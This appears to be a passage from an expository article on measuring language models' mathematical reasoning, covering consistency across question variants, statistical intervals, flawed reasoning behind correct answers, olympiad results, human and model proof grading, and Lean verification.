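| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 36.9% | 22.7% | 2.0% | 0.1% |
| Skywork-OR1-Math-7B | 73.9% | 72.0% | 57.0% | 19.3% |
| Light-R1-7B-DS | 78.6% | 75.8% | 54.9% | 25.0% |
| DAPO-Qwen-32B | 92.3% | 85.7% | 69.8% | 46.2% |
| o4-mini at high effort | 100% | 98.2% | 93.4% | 91.3% |

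Light-R1's 54.9% is more than twice what independence would give, so its failures must cluster by question. It gets all the variants of some questions right and fails repeatedly on others. This pattern would be expected if some questions are too hard for it, and it is closer to consistency than to fragility. Failures can also cluster because a wrong formula in a template spoils all its variants. Light-R1 was also limited to 8,192 tokens per answer, and a question that needs long working is likely to hit that limit in every version.

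The 25% is slightly too low, because not every question had five variants. The 40 AMC questions produced 183 variants, and one of the printed templates allows only three values. For AIME 2024, 24 templates with five variants each would give the total of 126 if the six questions that couldn't be turned into templates were included once, unchanged. A model has to answer a question with one version correctly only once. If the AMC set also kept its three unadaptable questions, independent answers would give about 30%, still far below 54.9%.

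The headline results of *VAR-MATH* depend heavily on the scoring rule. For the six models with 7 billion parameters, the all-variants score was on average 48% lower than original accuracy on AMC 2023, 59% lower on AIME 2024 and 73% lower on AIME 2025. With the average variant score, the declines were only 15%, 16% and 14%, which suggests that these models depend much less on the original numbers. Some models still had real losses, especially Qwen2.5-Math-7B, whose score on the AMC questions fell by 14 points.

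### Giving the original the same number of chances to fail

Comparing 78.6% with 54.9% gives the original question one chance to go wrong and the variants five. The fair comparison is between five correct runs on the original and five correct variants. If the model gets $c_i$ of $R$ runs at the original of question $i$ right, the score for $V$ correct runs is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\binom{c_i}{V}\Big/\binom{R}{V},$$

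which is G-Pass@k, described earlier, with every run required to be right. Raising the observed share $c_i/R$ to the fifth power would overstate it. For a question with 8 correct runs out of 16, the power gives 3.1% and the formula gives 1.3%.

Yao and colleagues don't report this score for Light-R1, but the model's 78.6% accuracy limits what it can be. Light-R1 would get all five runs right on 30% of questions if it had a 78.6% chance of solving each question on every run, and on 78.6% if it always solved that share of the questions and never solved the rest. The all-variants score of 54.9% is in the middle of that range, so the published figures don't show whether Light-R1 was any less consistent across new numbers than across repeats of the same question.

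In the invented table, the model gets all three runs of the original right 62.5% of the time and all three rewordings right 32.5% of the time, so rewording lowers the score by 30 points. Comparing 32.5% with the original accuracy of 70% would have overstated the effect of rewording.

All-variants scores are also comparable only when they use the same number of variants. A model with an independent 95% chance of solving each variant scores 86% with three variants and 77% with five. The treatment of runs matters even more. *Beyond Compression* (2026) counts a paraphrase as solved if any of 16 runs is correct, and reports that Qwen3-4B solved all three paraphrases of 26% of problems before post-training and 84% afterwards. Under that rule, a model with only a 20% chance of solving each paraphrase on each run would solve all three 92% of the time, compared with less than 1% if it had one run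 at each. The 84% is good evidence that the model can solve each paraphrase within 16 tries, but a user who asks once should expect a lower success rate.

### Nine models and fifty reworded theorems

Thomas and Thomas (2026) introduced the CIR in *FormInv*, where they tested nine models on true-or-false statements. They took 50 theorems from Mathlib, a library of mathematics checked in Lean, and had GPT-4o reword each one in up to seven ways. Some rewordings changed the sentence structure, while others swapped the sides of an inequality or replaced a term with its definition. GPT-4o correctly answered "true" when asked whether every natural number divides zero, but "false" when asked whether zero has every natural number as a divisor.

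The models differed more in consistency than in accuracy. Accuracy over all 366 statements ranged from 86.0% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 96.4% for DeepSeek V3 and o4-mini, a spread of about 10 points. The all-variants score, which here included the original wording, ranged from 50% for Haiku to 82% for DeepSeek V3 and GPT-4o, a spread of 32 points.

Thomas and Thomas then checked how much of this was compounding. They randomly shuffled each model's right and wrong marks across all the statements 10,000 times, recalculating the all-variants score each time. Shuffling keeps the model's accuracy the same but breaks any link between versions of one theorem. The shuffled marks gave a range of 40 points, more than the 32 observed, so differences in accuracy are enough to explain the whole range. The real scores were about nine points higher than the shuffled ones on average, because failures clustered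 by theorem, as they did in *VAR-MATH*.

To compare the models on equal terms, Thomas and Thomas used only the 43 theorems that all nine models answered correctly in their original wording, and left out rewordings that their checks had flagged as faulty. DeepSeek V3 got at least one rewording wrong for two theorems, a CIR of 4.7%, and Haiku for 18, a CIR of 41.9%. They argue that the compounding objection can't be made against the CIR, since the model got every included theorem right in its original wording. That goes too far, because the model must still get every rewording right. A model with an independent 95% chance on each of six rewordings would have a CIR of 26%. A CIR should therefore always be reported with the number of rewordings.

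However, chance isn't the main reason for Haiku's result. Thomas and Thomas repeated the test with eight runs per statement and counted a rewording as a failure only if the model got it right in at most two runs. Haiku still failed at least one rewording for 35.4% of the theorems it knew, compared with 37.5% when they also counted less consistent failures. The figure for Claude Sonnet 4.6 was 10.6%. Haiku's failure rate was clearly higher than the other models', but most of the others were between 8% and 18%, too close to rank with 50 theorems.

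This is good evidence that wording affected Haiku's answers, but the test differs greatly from ordinary mathematical problem-solving. The non-reasoning models had to answer "true" or "false" within 20 tokens, so their results describe judgments made without written working. The two reasoning models, o4-mini and DeepSeek R1, could write up to 4,096 tokens, and their answers on 100 harder theorems varied less between wordings than any other model's.

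All 50 theorems are true, so a program that always answered "true" would have a CIR of zero. To check for this, Thomas and Thomas wrote a subtly false version of each theorem and tested Sonnet and Haiku on rewordings of the false versions. Neither model had a strong bias towards "true". DeepSeek V3, which had the lowest CIR, was given only a pilot test of 25 false statements. It called eight of them true, more than any other model did, so its apparent consistency may partly reflect a bias towards answering "true".

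The answer key also follows Lean's conventions. One theorem is that the square root of any real number is at least zero. Sonnet accepted this but rejected the same inequality written the other way round, which is certainly inconsistent. But "false" was a defensible answer to both, because negative numbers have no real square root in ordinary mathematics. The theorem is true only because Lean defines the root of a negative number as zero.

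A larger set of 103 theorems gave a similar result, with a CIR of 41.7% for Haiku and 9.5% for DeepSeek V3 on 84 shared theorems. Thomas and Thomas call the larger set independent, but it includes the original 50 theorems. None of the nine models is among the leading systems of late 2026.

### Choosing and checking the variants

A tester should choose the kinds of change before seeing any results, because the choice can decide which model looks better. When Thomas and Thomas swapped the sides of a comparison, Sonnet failed 16.7% of the statements and GPT-4o failed none. When they replaced terms with definitions, GPT-4o failed 10% and Sonnet 6%. These groups are small, and Sonnet's 16.7% appears to be two statements out of 12, but a benchmark of swapped comparisons would favour GPT-4o and one of definitions would favour Sonnet. Reporting each kind of change separately lets readers apply the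 results to their own uses.

New numbers should have about as many digits as the old ones, since the variants in *GSM-Symbolic* had larger numbers than the originals. The range should also include the original values, so that the program can reproduce the original question and its answer. The answers should vary too, because otherwise a model that remembered the original answer would get every variant right. In three of the eleven example templates printed in *VAR-MATH*, the answer is the same for every variant. One asks for the probability that a jumping frog lands on a given number, which is always one half.

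Someone then has to check that each variant's wording matches its answer key. An AIME 2024 problem has Jen pick four numbers from $S = \{1,2,3,\cdots,9,10\}$ in a lottery. The printed template in *VAR-MATH* replaces only the 10, so one variant reads $\{1,2,3,\cdots,9,15\}$. The answer formula uses all the whole numbers from 1 to 15 and gives 376. Read literally, however, the set still has ten members, so the answer is still 116. A grader would mark 116 wrong, and a researcher might take it as a sign of memorisation.

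Rewordings can introduce errors just as easily. GPT-4o turned "if a number divides two others, it divides their sum" into a claim that a number divides a sum "exactly when it divides each" part. That is false, because 2 divides 1 + 1 but doesn't divide 1. People checked 15 rewordings that changed connecting words such as "if" and found errors of this sort in seven. Removing those seven lowered the failure rate for that kind of change from 22% to about 11%.

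### Flagging faulty variants, and the MathCheck ranking

Thomas and Thomas found many faulty rewordings by looking for ones that most models fail after getting the original right. They flag a rewording if at least six of nine models, or three of four, fail it in this way. The method costs under $10. They also applied it to MathCheck, a 2024 benchmark with rewordings written by a language model, and flagged four of its 129 groups of questions. Removing those four changed the ranking of the models. The numbers of correct groups below are calculated from the published percentages.

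| Model | All 129 groups | After removing four |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 123 (95.3%) | 123 (98.4%) |
| GPT-4o | 122 (94.6%) | 119 (95.2%) |
| Claude Haiku | 121 (93.8%) | 121 (96.8%) |
| DeepSeek V3 | 120 (93.0%) | 120 (96.0%) |

GPT-4o fell from second place to fourth because it had matched the answer key on three of the removed groups. Thomas and Thomas conclude that the faulty rewordings had inflated its score. But neighbouring models had been only one group apart, so almost any small change could have reordered them.

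The filter is also biased against a model that succeeds where the others fail. With four models, it removes any rewording that three of them get wrong, so if the fourth answered correctly, it loses credit. This would happen even if the rewording was sound and the fourth model had interpreted it more accurately. In one flagged group, the other three models answered 1,200 feet, the length of a throw, but the answer key gave 200 feet, the distance by which the throw went out of range. A person has to decide whether that question was misleading or just difficult.

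The filter also misses errors. Thomas and Thomas inspected 40 of the MathCheck groups by hand and found four with faulty or ambiguous rewordings, none of which the filter had flagged. In one, "four times as old" had become "four times more than", which strictly means five times. The models gave the intended answer anyway, so their answers didn't reveal the error. As in an audit of an answer key, people should review the flagged variants and check some of the unflagged ones. The tester should also publish the scores with and without the removed variants.

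### Intervals for related questions

Variants of one question aren't independent, and ignoring this makes the intervals too narrow. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a standard error that allows for this. With $n$ answers in total and $s_{ic}$ as the score on version $i$ in question family $c$,

$$\text{SE}^2 = \text{SE}_{\text{independent}}^2 + \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{c}\sum_{i}\sum_{j\ne i}(s_{ic}-\bar s)(s_{jc}-\bar s).$$

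The extra term is positive when a model tends to get versions in the same family right or wrong together. Miller's clearest example for mathematics is MGSM, which has 250 school problems, each in ten languages. For one Anthropic model, the standard error rose from 0.86 to 1.62 points when Miller grouped the translations of each problem.

If each family has $m$ versions with an average correlation of $\rho$ between them, the variance grows by a factor of about $1+(m-1)\rho$. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) also uses this formula for differences between models. For MGSM the factor is 3.5, which implies a correlation of about 0.28. Its 2,500 answers therefore contain about as much information as 700 answers to unrelated questions.

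Resampling whole families also gives an interval for any measure in this section, including the CIR. The tester draws $N$ question families at random, with replacement, and keeps every version and run of each one drawn. The tester repeats this a few thousand times, recalculates the measure on each sample, and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. Drawing single answers instead would ignore how answers within a family are related. In *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), a benchmark of research ideas, resampling whole groups of related comparisons widened the intervals by 11–27% but didn't change the ranking of the models.

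This method needs many families. Grouped standard errors were also unreliable on small tests in simulations by Bowyer and colleagues. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) simulated many kinds of interval and strongly advises against resampling with fewer than 100 items. Below that number, a tester with one run per version can treat each family as one yes-or-no result and use the Wilson interval. For the 43 shared theorems in *FormInv*, this gives a CIR interval of 1–15% for DeepSeek V3 and 28–57% for Haiku. For averages over several runs, Arawjo recommends an interval calculated on the log-odds scale, which keeps it between 0 and 100%.

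More runs and more variants can't make up for too few questions. Thomas and Thomas estimate that an all-variants score near 75% has a margin of error of about 12 points with 50 theorems, 8 with 100 and 6 with 200.

### Testing whether one kind of change does the damage

Suppose a model answers 60 questions, once in each of three forms: original, reworded and with new numbers. It gets 40 questions right in all three forms, 8 wrong in all three, and 12 wrong in exactly one. Its average score is 80%, and it gets 67% of the questions right in all three forms, regardless of which forms those 12 failures are in. If all 12 are in the form with new numbers, the numbers are probably the problem, but if there are four in each form, no form is harder than the others.

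Cochran's Q, a test from 1950, tells these cases apart. Let $k$ be the number of forms, $C_j$ the number of questions right in form $j$, $R_i$ the number of forms in which question $i$ is right, and $T$ the total number of right answers. Then

$$Q = \frac{(k-1)\left(k\sum_j C_j^2 - T^2\right)}{kT - \sum_i R_i^2}.$$

If the form makes no difference, $Q$ approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with $k-1$ degrees of freedom. With all 12 failures in one form, $Q$ is 24, and chance would produce a value that large less than once in 100,000 tests. With four failures in each form, $Q$ is zero. A low $Q$ therefore means only that the failures are spread fairly evenly across the forms, and the model may still be inconsistent.

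The test takes one right-or-wrong answer per cell. For repeated runs or unequal numbers of variants, a mixed regression is more suitable. It can extend the model that Długosz and colleagues used for *GSM-Symbolic*:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{correct})}{1-P(\text{correct})} = \beta_0 + \beta_{\text{kind}} + u_i + w_{iv}.$$

As before, $u_i$ is the adjustment for question $i$. Each kind of change now has its own effect, $\beta_{\text{kind}}$, and $w_{iv}$ is an adjustment for one particular version. If the $w_{iv}$ vary a lot, the model is sensitive to details that the kind of change doesn't capture. Separating this sensitivity from chance requires repeated runs.

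*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published in February 2026 by NIST, the US standards agency, recommends this kind of regression for benchmarks in general. In one of its examples, a group of models averaged about 83% both on word problems about tables and on judging whether arguments are valid. The models answered each table question more consistently from run to run than each argument question, and the table questions varied more in difficulty, but the averages alone don't show either difference.

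These regressions rest on more assumptions than simple averages, and they can fail on small datasets. Some of the first fits by Długosz and colleagues didn't converge, and the team switched to resampling whole templates, which changed whether several models' results were statistically significant. Any report should therefore include the simpler measures, with the regression as an addition.

### A sample report

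The following report uses an invented model and benchmark. The intervals come from the variation between question families.

Model X, version 1.0, ran at high effort without tools, with a limit of 64,000 tokens per answer. An answer that reached the limit counted as wrong.

The question set had 400 originals, each with five variants. Three variants had new wording and the same numbers, and two had new numbers of the same length. Two people solved every variant without seeing the answer key. They also reviewed each variant that most of six models failed, and corrected nine before the final test.

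Runs: ten per version, including the original, for a total of 24,000 answers.

| Measure | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original accuracy | 90.0% | 87.5–92.5% |
| Average variant score | 86.0% | 83.4–88.6% |
| All-variants score (five variants) | 70.3% | 65.9–74.8% |
| Five correct runs on the original | 85.3% | 81.9–88.7% |
| Five correct original runs minus all-variants score | 15.0 points | 11.5–18.5 points |
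| Spread within a question, without run noise | 19 points | 16–21 points |
| CIR (three rewordings) | 16.0% | 12.5–19.5% |
| CIR with three reruns of the original instead | 4.9% | 3.3–6.4% |

| Kind of change | Variants per question | Average score (95% interval) | All variants of this kind right | Same number of original runs right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New wording | 3 | 86.7% (84.1–89.2%) | 76.3% | 86.3% |
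| New numbers | 2 | 85.0% (81.8–88.2%) | 82.5% | 87.5% |

Because Model X is invented, the report can be checked against its known behavior. The model always solves 280 of the 400 questions in every form. It always fails one rewording of another 40, and both new-number versions of a further 20. It has a 50% chance on every version of 40 more and never solves the last 20. So 60 questions, or 15%, depend on the version. This is exactly the difference between the share of questions solved in all five original runs and the share solved in all five variants. Subtracting the average variant score from original accuracy would have given 4 points, and subtracting the all-variants score would have given nearly 20.

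## Can a correct answer come from unsound reasoning?

The consistency measures in the last section still count only final answers. A model could get full marks by using the same unjustified shortcut on every version of a question. Researchers who have read the steps that led to correct answers have often found serious mistakes, at least in models from 2024 and 2025.

### Right answers from bad arguments

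Sometimes two errors cancel out. In the problem about Ali's and John's schools, a model might calculate 120 / 8 as 16, double that to get 32, and then add 120 and 32 to get 150. The division and the addition are both wrong, but 150 matches the answer key.

Guessing works best when there are few possible answers. *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (Sheng, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) introduced IneqMath, a test of 200 olympiad-level problems. About half give two expressions and six options for the relation between them, such as "≥" or "none of the above". A program that always chose the most common answer would get 26% of these right.

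The other IneqMath problems ask for the best possible constant, which a model can often find by numerical search. One example asks for the largest $C$ such that, for all real numbers $x$, $y$ and $z$,

$$\sqrt{x^2+(1-y)^2}+\sqrt{y^2+(1-z)^2}+\sqrt{z^2+(1-x)^2}\;\ge\; C.$$

Setting all three numbers to 1/2 makes the left side $3\sqrt{2}/2$, or about 2.12. A model that tries a few other values, finds nothing smaller and answers $3\sqrt{2}/2$ is right but hasn't ruled out the values it didn't try. Trying equal numbers fails on other problems, such as maximizing $x^2y+y^2z+z^2x$ for non-negative $x$, $y$ and $z$ that add up to 3. Setting them all to 1 gives 3, but the values 2, 1 and 0 give 4.

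### A guess that gives 163

Models can also spot a pattern in small cases and assume that it continues. A Putnam problem that Gulati and colleagues adapted for automatic grading shows how well this can work. If $m$ and $n$ have no common factor, multiplying each number from 1 to $n$ by $m$ and replacing each result with its remainder on division by $n$ (writing $n$ instead of 0) only rearranges the numbers. The original problem is to find every $n$ for which, for every such $m$, doing some rearrangement twice has the same effect. The adapted version asks for the sum of the first $k$ such values of $n$, where $k$ is 10 in this example.

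For $n=3$, multiplying by 2 swaps 1 and 2 and leaves 3 alone. No rearrangement does that when repeated, so 3 fails. For $n=6$, the only multiplication that moves anything is by 5, which swaps 1 with 5 and 2 with 4. Moving 1 to 2, 2 to 5, 5 to 4 and 4 to 1 has that effect when done twice, so 6 works. A short program that tests every $n$ up to 10 finds that 1, 2, 6 and 10 work. The obvious guess is that the list continues in steps of four, up to 34 for the tenth number, and the sum is then

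$$1 + 2 + 6 + 10 + \dots + 34 = 163.$$

The answer key's formula, $2k^2-4k+3$, also gives 163, so a final-answer grader would award the point. But the model has tested only ten numbers.

A proof has to cover all of them. Any rearrangement consists of loops, in which each number moves to the next one's place. Doing a rearrangement twice splits each loop of even length into two equal loops and keeps each loop of odd length as a single loop. So for each even length, the result has an even number of loops of that length. Conversely, any rearrangement with this property is the result of doing some rearrangement twice.

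If $n$ is twice an odd number, adding $n/2$ pairs each even number with an odd one, and multiplication sends partners to partners. All the loops therefore come in pairs, so $n$ works. If $n$ is a multiple of 4, multiplying by $n-1$ makes $n/2-1$ separate swaps, which is an odd number of loops of length two, so $n$ fails. Odd numbers above 1 also fail, by a slightly longer argument.

An unproved pattern can fail even after holding for several cases. Joining points on a circle with straight lines divides it into at most 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 regions for one to five points, but the maximum for six points is 31, not 32.

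Gulati and colleagues found similar gaps in solutions by OpenAI's o1-preview. The model mostly followed the reference solution's approach but often used claims it hadn't justified. They judged that a human marker would give those claims little credit, even when the final answer was right.

### How much do scores fall when someone checks the steps?

Sheng and colleagues measured the gap between correct answers and sound reasoning on IneqMath. Olympiad medallists wrote the test problems, and 29 models were instructed to answer them with rigorous steps. One language-model grader checked the final answer. Four others checked the reasoning for conclusions drawn from a few examples, missing steps, unjustified rounding and miscalculations. A solution counted as fully correct only if it passed all five checks.

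| Model | Correct answer | Correct answer and sound steps |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 mini | 71.5% | 6.0% |
| o4-mini | 65.0% | 15.5% |
| o1 | 62.5% | 8.0% |
| GPT-4o | 37.5% | 3.0% |
| o3 | 37.0% | 21.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.0% | 6.0% |

Grok 3 mini gets far more final answers right than o3, but o3 ranks higher when the steps are also checked. The last two rows also reflect a limit of 10,000 tokens, which was too low for some models. With a higher limit, o3 reached about 31% with sound steps, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 43% on a sample of 40 problems.

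False alarms by the graders can explain only a small part of these drops. If each of the four step graders wrongly rejected 5% of sound solutions, independently of the others, a sound solution would pass all four 81% of the time. Grok 3 mini's score would then fall from 71.5% to about 58%, rather than to the 6% observed. However, on 80 solutions marked by people, the grader for miscalculations was right only 71% of the time. The grader for missing steps, which rejected 85% of solutions on average, was right 96% of the time.

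*The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) used human graders instead. Thirteen former olympiad contestants and national finalists marked 5,062 proofs by six models as correct or incorrect. For 112 final-answer problems from MathArena, the team kept only solutions with the right answer and checked whether the proof was valid.

Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 had similar final-answer scores, but when a valid proof was required, Gemini 2.5 Pro lost only 8% of its accuracy, while o3 lost almost 30%. Only 59.5% of o3's answers came with a correct proof. If that figure counts all its answers, right or wrong, nearly a third of its correct answers lacked a correct proof.

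These losses are much smaller than most of those on IneqMath, probably in part because IneqMath's answers are easier to guess. A model can find the best constant in an inequality by trying equal values for the variables, whereas finding the whole number that a contest problem asks for often requires working through most of the argument. IneqMath solutions were also graded more strictly, since a single missing step could fail a solution, while the human graders could excuse minor omissions.

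Correct answers are more likely to come from flawed reasoning on harder problems. *ProcessBench* (2024) collected solutions by models of that year and had people look for the first mistake in each. Among solutions with correct final answers, 3.5% contained an error on the easiest set of problems, compared with 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH, two collections of olympiad problems. A correct answer is therefore weaker evidence of sound reasoning on the harder benchmarks that testers now rely on.

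### From near zero to full marks at the olympiads

Early results on proof-only contests were very poor. *Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) tested eleven models on the March 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), starting within hours of the problems' release. Each model wrote four solutions to each of the six problems. Two experts marked every solution out of 7, so the maximum score across the six problems was 42.

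A version of DeepSeek-R1 released that May had the best average, 12.6 points. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 10.3, and seven of the models scored 2 points or less. Only one of the 168 solutions those seven wrote got full marks.

The most common error was faulty logic, including crucial steps that a model called trivial and didn't prove. Models also assumed that patterns in small cases would continue. Some put a final answer in a marked box when the problem hadn't asked for one, a habit that Petrov and colleagues link to training that rewards final answers. One problem asked for all positive integers with a certain property, and Alibaba's QwQ correctly worked out that every even number has it but then put only the number 2 in the box.

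These scores are now out of date. At the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) in July 2025, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each earned 35 of 42 points, enough for a gold medal. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* quotes OpenAI's statement that its system worked in two sessions of four and a half hours, without tools or internet access, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. Both systems outperformed the models then available to the public, the best of which scored below 40% on the same problems, according to Balunovic and colleagues.

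Epoch AI's *We Didn't Learn Much From the IMO* argues that this was a smaller advance than it seemed. In March, models such as o3-mini had already shown much of the ability that many of the USAMO problems required, and small improvements were enough to produce full solutions. On this view, the USAMO scores had made the models look further from success than they were.

In July 2026, AI systems achieved perfect scores at the IMO. Chen (2026) reports in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* that dots-note-3.0, from the Chinese company RedNote, earned all 42 points. InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей. Штучний інтелект вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (2026) adds that Huawei's system got full marks, that RedNote's model worked without human help, and that the IMO's organisers graded its solutions. Only seven of the 666 human contestants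 had perfect scores. An investor, Deedy Das, also reported 42 points for four other systems, including models from OpenAI and Anthropic, but he ran that test himself.

The strongest systems can write complete proofs for very hard contest problems. Even so, a correct final answer from one of them doesn't show that its steps were sound, because the model may still take a shortcut when only the answer is graded.

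### Expert marking

A human expert can notice a missing case, follow an unusual method and give credit for partial progress. An olympiad rubric sets out how many points each part of a proof earns. The USAMO doesn't publish one, so Petrov and colleagues wrote their own from solutions they had checked.

Reading proofs is slow. The 13 judges of the Open Proof Corpus took four weeks to grade it. Proofs for research problems take longer to check, as First Proof's two-day review showed.

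Experts also disagree. Dekoninck and colleagues had a second judge mark about 10% of their proofs, and the two verdicts matched in 90.4% of cases. If each judge errs independently with probability $p$, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

$$0.904 = (1-p)^2 + p^2,$$

which gives $p \approx 5\%$. The true error rate could be higher, because two people can easily overlook the same subtle mistake. Most of the disagreements came from errors that one judge had missed, so clearer instructions wouldn't have prevented them.

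Markers disagree more about marks out of 7 than about whether a solution is right or wrong. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026), two experts marked 48 solutions to the 2025 USAMO problems. They gave the same mark on 58% of the solutions and were within one point of each other on 85%. A difference of a point or two between models may therefore depend on who marked their solutions.

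### Checking one step at a time

*ProcessBench* tests whether graders can find the earliest wrong step in a solution or report that there isn't one. Identifying the step is more useful than only giving a verdict on the whole solution, because a person can check the grader's claim quickly and a developer can see whether a model tends to miscalculate or to misuse theorems.

Grading each step takes more work as solutions get longer, and false alarms become more likely. A grader that wrongly rejects 1% of sound steps will reject a sound 50-step proof about 39% of the time, if its mistakes are independent. It can also miss errors that don't belong to any one step, such as a missing case in a proof whose statements are all true.

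### Teacher-forced accuracy

Gulati and colleagues proposed a much cheaper measure, teacher-forced accuracy (TFA), which needs no grader. The tester shows the model a question and the first part of a reference solution, and checks whether the model's most probable next token is the one that follows. This is repeated for every token. If $s_i$ is token $i$ of the reference solution, $\hat s_i$ is the model's prediction for it and $N$ is the number of tokens, then

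$$\text{TFA} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[\hat s_i = s_i],$$

where the bracket counts 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. A single pass through the solution gives all the predictions, which costs far less than having the model write its own. But the tester needs access to the model's probabilities, so Gulati and colleagues couldn't calculate TFA for GPT-4o or o1-preview.

The measure shows how well a model predicts a solution written by someone else. It can't detect errors in the model's own solution, because the model doesn't write a solution. Predicting "hence" where the reference has "so" lowers the score as much as predicting 16 instead of 15. Predicting a different but valid method also lowers the score, while having memorised the reference solution raises it.

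On the Putnam problems, TFA had a correlation of 0.52 with final-answer accuracy, where 1 is a perfect match. The base version of Gemma-7B had the highest TFA, 0.784, but solved only 24 of the 522 problems. Qwen2-Math-7B-Instruct solved 60 with a lower TFA of 0.758. Agreement with final answers is also an odd way to validate TFA, which is meant to measure what final answers don't show. Comparing TFA with expert marks would be a better test, which Gulati and colleagues leave for future work.

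### Language models as proof graders

A language model can grade a proof in minutes, but early attempts produced scores that were far too high. Petrov and colleagues had three models grade the USAMO solutions, giving each model their rubric, a correct solution and a marked example. The table shows some of the average totals out of 42.

| Solutions by | Human experts | o4-mini as grader | o3-mini as grader |
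|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (May) | 12.6 | 12.0 | 18.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.3 | 13.8 | 19.6 |
| o1-pro | 1.2 | 12.8 | 19.3 |
| QwQ | 1.2 | 7.1 | 23.8 |

Human experts ranked QwQ near the bottom, but the o3-mini grader gave it the highest total. The o4-mini grader was closer to the experts but favoured solutions from OpenAI, its own developer.

Within months, models got much better at judging whether a proof was correct. On 292 proofs from the Open Proof Corpus, GPT-5 agreed with the human verdict 89.3% of the time, about as often as a second person would, and cost roughly 40 cents per proof. Only 36% of these proofs were correct, so a grader that rejected everything would have scored 64%, higher than GPT-4.1's 61.4%. Three of the four models tested on their own work judged it less accurately than other models' proofs, which is a problem for any system that checks itself.

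*Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) introduced IMO-Bench, which tests final answers, proofs and grading separately. GPT-5 scored 65.6% on the 400 answer problems but only 20.0% on the 30 advanced proof problems. The two sets contain different problems, so the gap doesn't measure only the added difficulty of writing a proof. The team also built an automatic proof grader by giving Gemini 2.5 Pro a reference solution and marking guidelines. Across 14 public models, the grader's average marks on the advanced problems had a correlation of 0.93 with experts' marks.

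Individual marks could still be unreliable. An average over 30 problems hides many separate mistakes, and a grader that gave every proof two extra points would still have a perfect correlation. Luong and colleagues found that their grader sometimes missed high-level logical errors and was too harsh on unconventional but correct solutions. In a separate test, models had to sort 1,000 solutions into four grades without a reference solution or guidelines. The best model, o3, chose the right grade 54.0% of the time, compared with about 25% for random guessing.

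Ospanov and colleagues made a harder test by deliberately inserting subtle errors into correct USAMO solutions. They measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, which penalises large differences more than small ones:

$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,E_{ij}}.$$

Here $O_{ij}$ is the number of solutions that got mark $i$ from one grader and $j$ from the other, and $E_{ij}$ is the number expected if the marks were unrelated. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance-level agreement gives 0. The two human experts reached 0.76. Models given a reference solution and rubric all scored below 0.70 under ordinary prompting. Without them, the best model reached 0.53.

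A method that uses more computation raised Gemini 3 Pro's agreement from about 0.45 to 0.63. A model argues for each possible mark from 0 to 7, rates how fair each argument is, and then spends more time on the promising ones. The method needs a reference solution, which doesn't exist for an open problem.

These results conflict with GPT-5's success less than they appear to, because choosing among eight marks is harder than deciding whether a proof is right, and the errors were designed to be hard to find. The figures are also imprecise because they come from only 48 solutions to six problems. Still, model graders are better suited to comparing average scores or choosing which proofs a person should read than to certifying that a single proof is correct.

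### Proofs checked in Lean

Lean's kernel, a small program at its core, checks every inference in a proof against fixed rules, so no one has to judge whether a step is convincing. If a proof passes, the formal statement follows from Lean's axioms, barring a bug in the kernel. The tester still has to reject proofs that contain Lean's placeholder for a missing argument or add new axioms, and can find them by having Lean list everything a proof depends on.

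Lean can usually check a finished proof quickly and with little computation. Writing the proof is harder, because it has to spell out details that a mathematician would skip. In mid-2025 this was a severe handicap for AI. On problems from the Putnam contest, Dekoninck and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote correct proofs in ordinary language for almost 83%, while the best openly available Lean model solved less than 19%. AI systems have since improved at writing Lean proofs, and GPT-6 Astra's disproofs of Erdős conjectures, described earlier, all passed Lean's check.

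Certainty about the proof doesn't extend to the translation of the problem. One USAMO 2025 problem gives positive integers $k$ and $d$, and asks for a proof that some number $N$ exists such that, for every odd $n > N$, all the digits of $n^k$ in base $2n$ are greater than $d$. Suppose someone formalises it with two phrases in the wrong order:

- Intended: there is an $N$ such that, for every odd $n$, if $n > N$ then the digits are all greater than $d$.
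- Mistaken: for every odd $n$ there is an $N$ such that, if $n > N$ then the digits are all greater than $d$.

The mistaken version is trivial. Setting $N = n$ for each $n$ makes $n > N$ false, so there is nothing to prove about the digits. Lean would correctly accept this proof, even though it has no bearing on the original problem.

Lean's conventions can also change a statement's meaning, as with the square roots of negative numbers mentioned earlier. In Lean's natural numbers, subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0. Someone who understands both the mathematics and Lean therefore has to compare the formal statement with the original. For a contest problem, this is much less work than checking a long proof, but research problems can depend on many definitions, and an error in any of them could change what the proof establishes.

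### Does it matter how the model found the proof?

All these methods except TFA assess what the model wrote, which may not be how it reached the answer. A model could reproduce a memorized answer or find one by numerical search, then write an argument to fit. Petrov and colleagues graded only the finished solutions, not the working that came before them. That working wouldn't be conclusive either, because it is also text the model produced and may leave out what determined the answer.

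A valid proof establishes a mathematical result however the model found it. People often guess first too. A mathematician might start the rearrangement problem by testing ten small numbers, and nobody would object if a proof followed.

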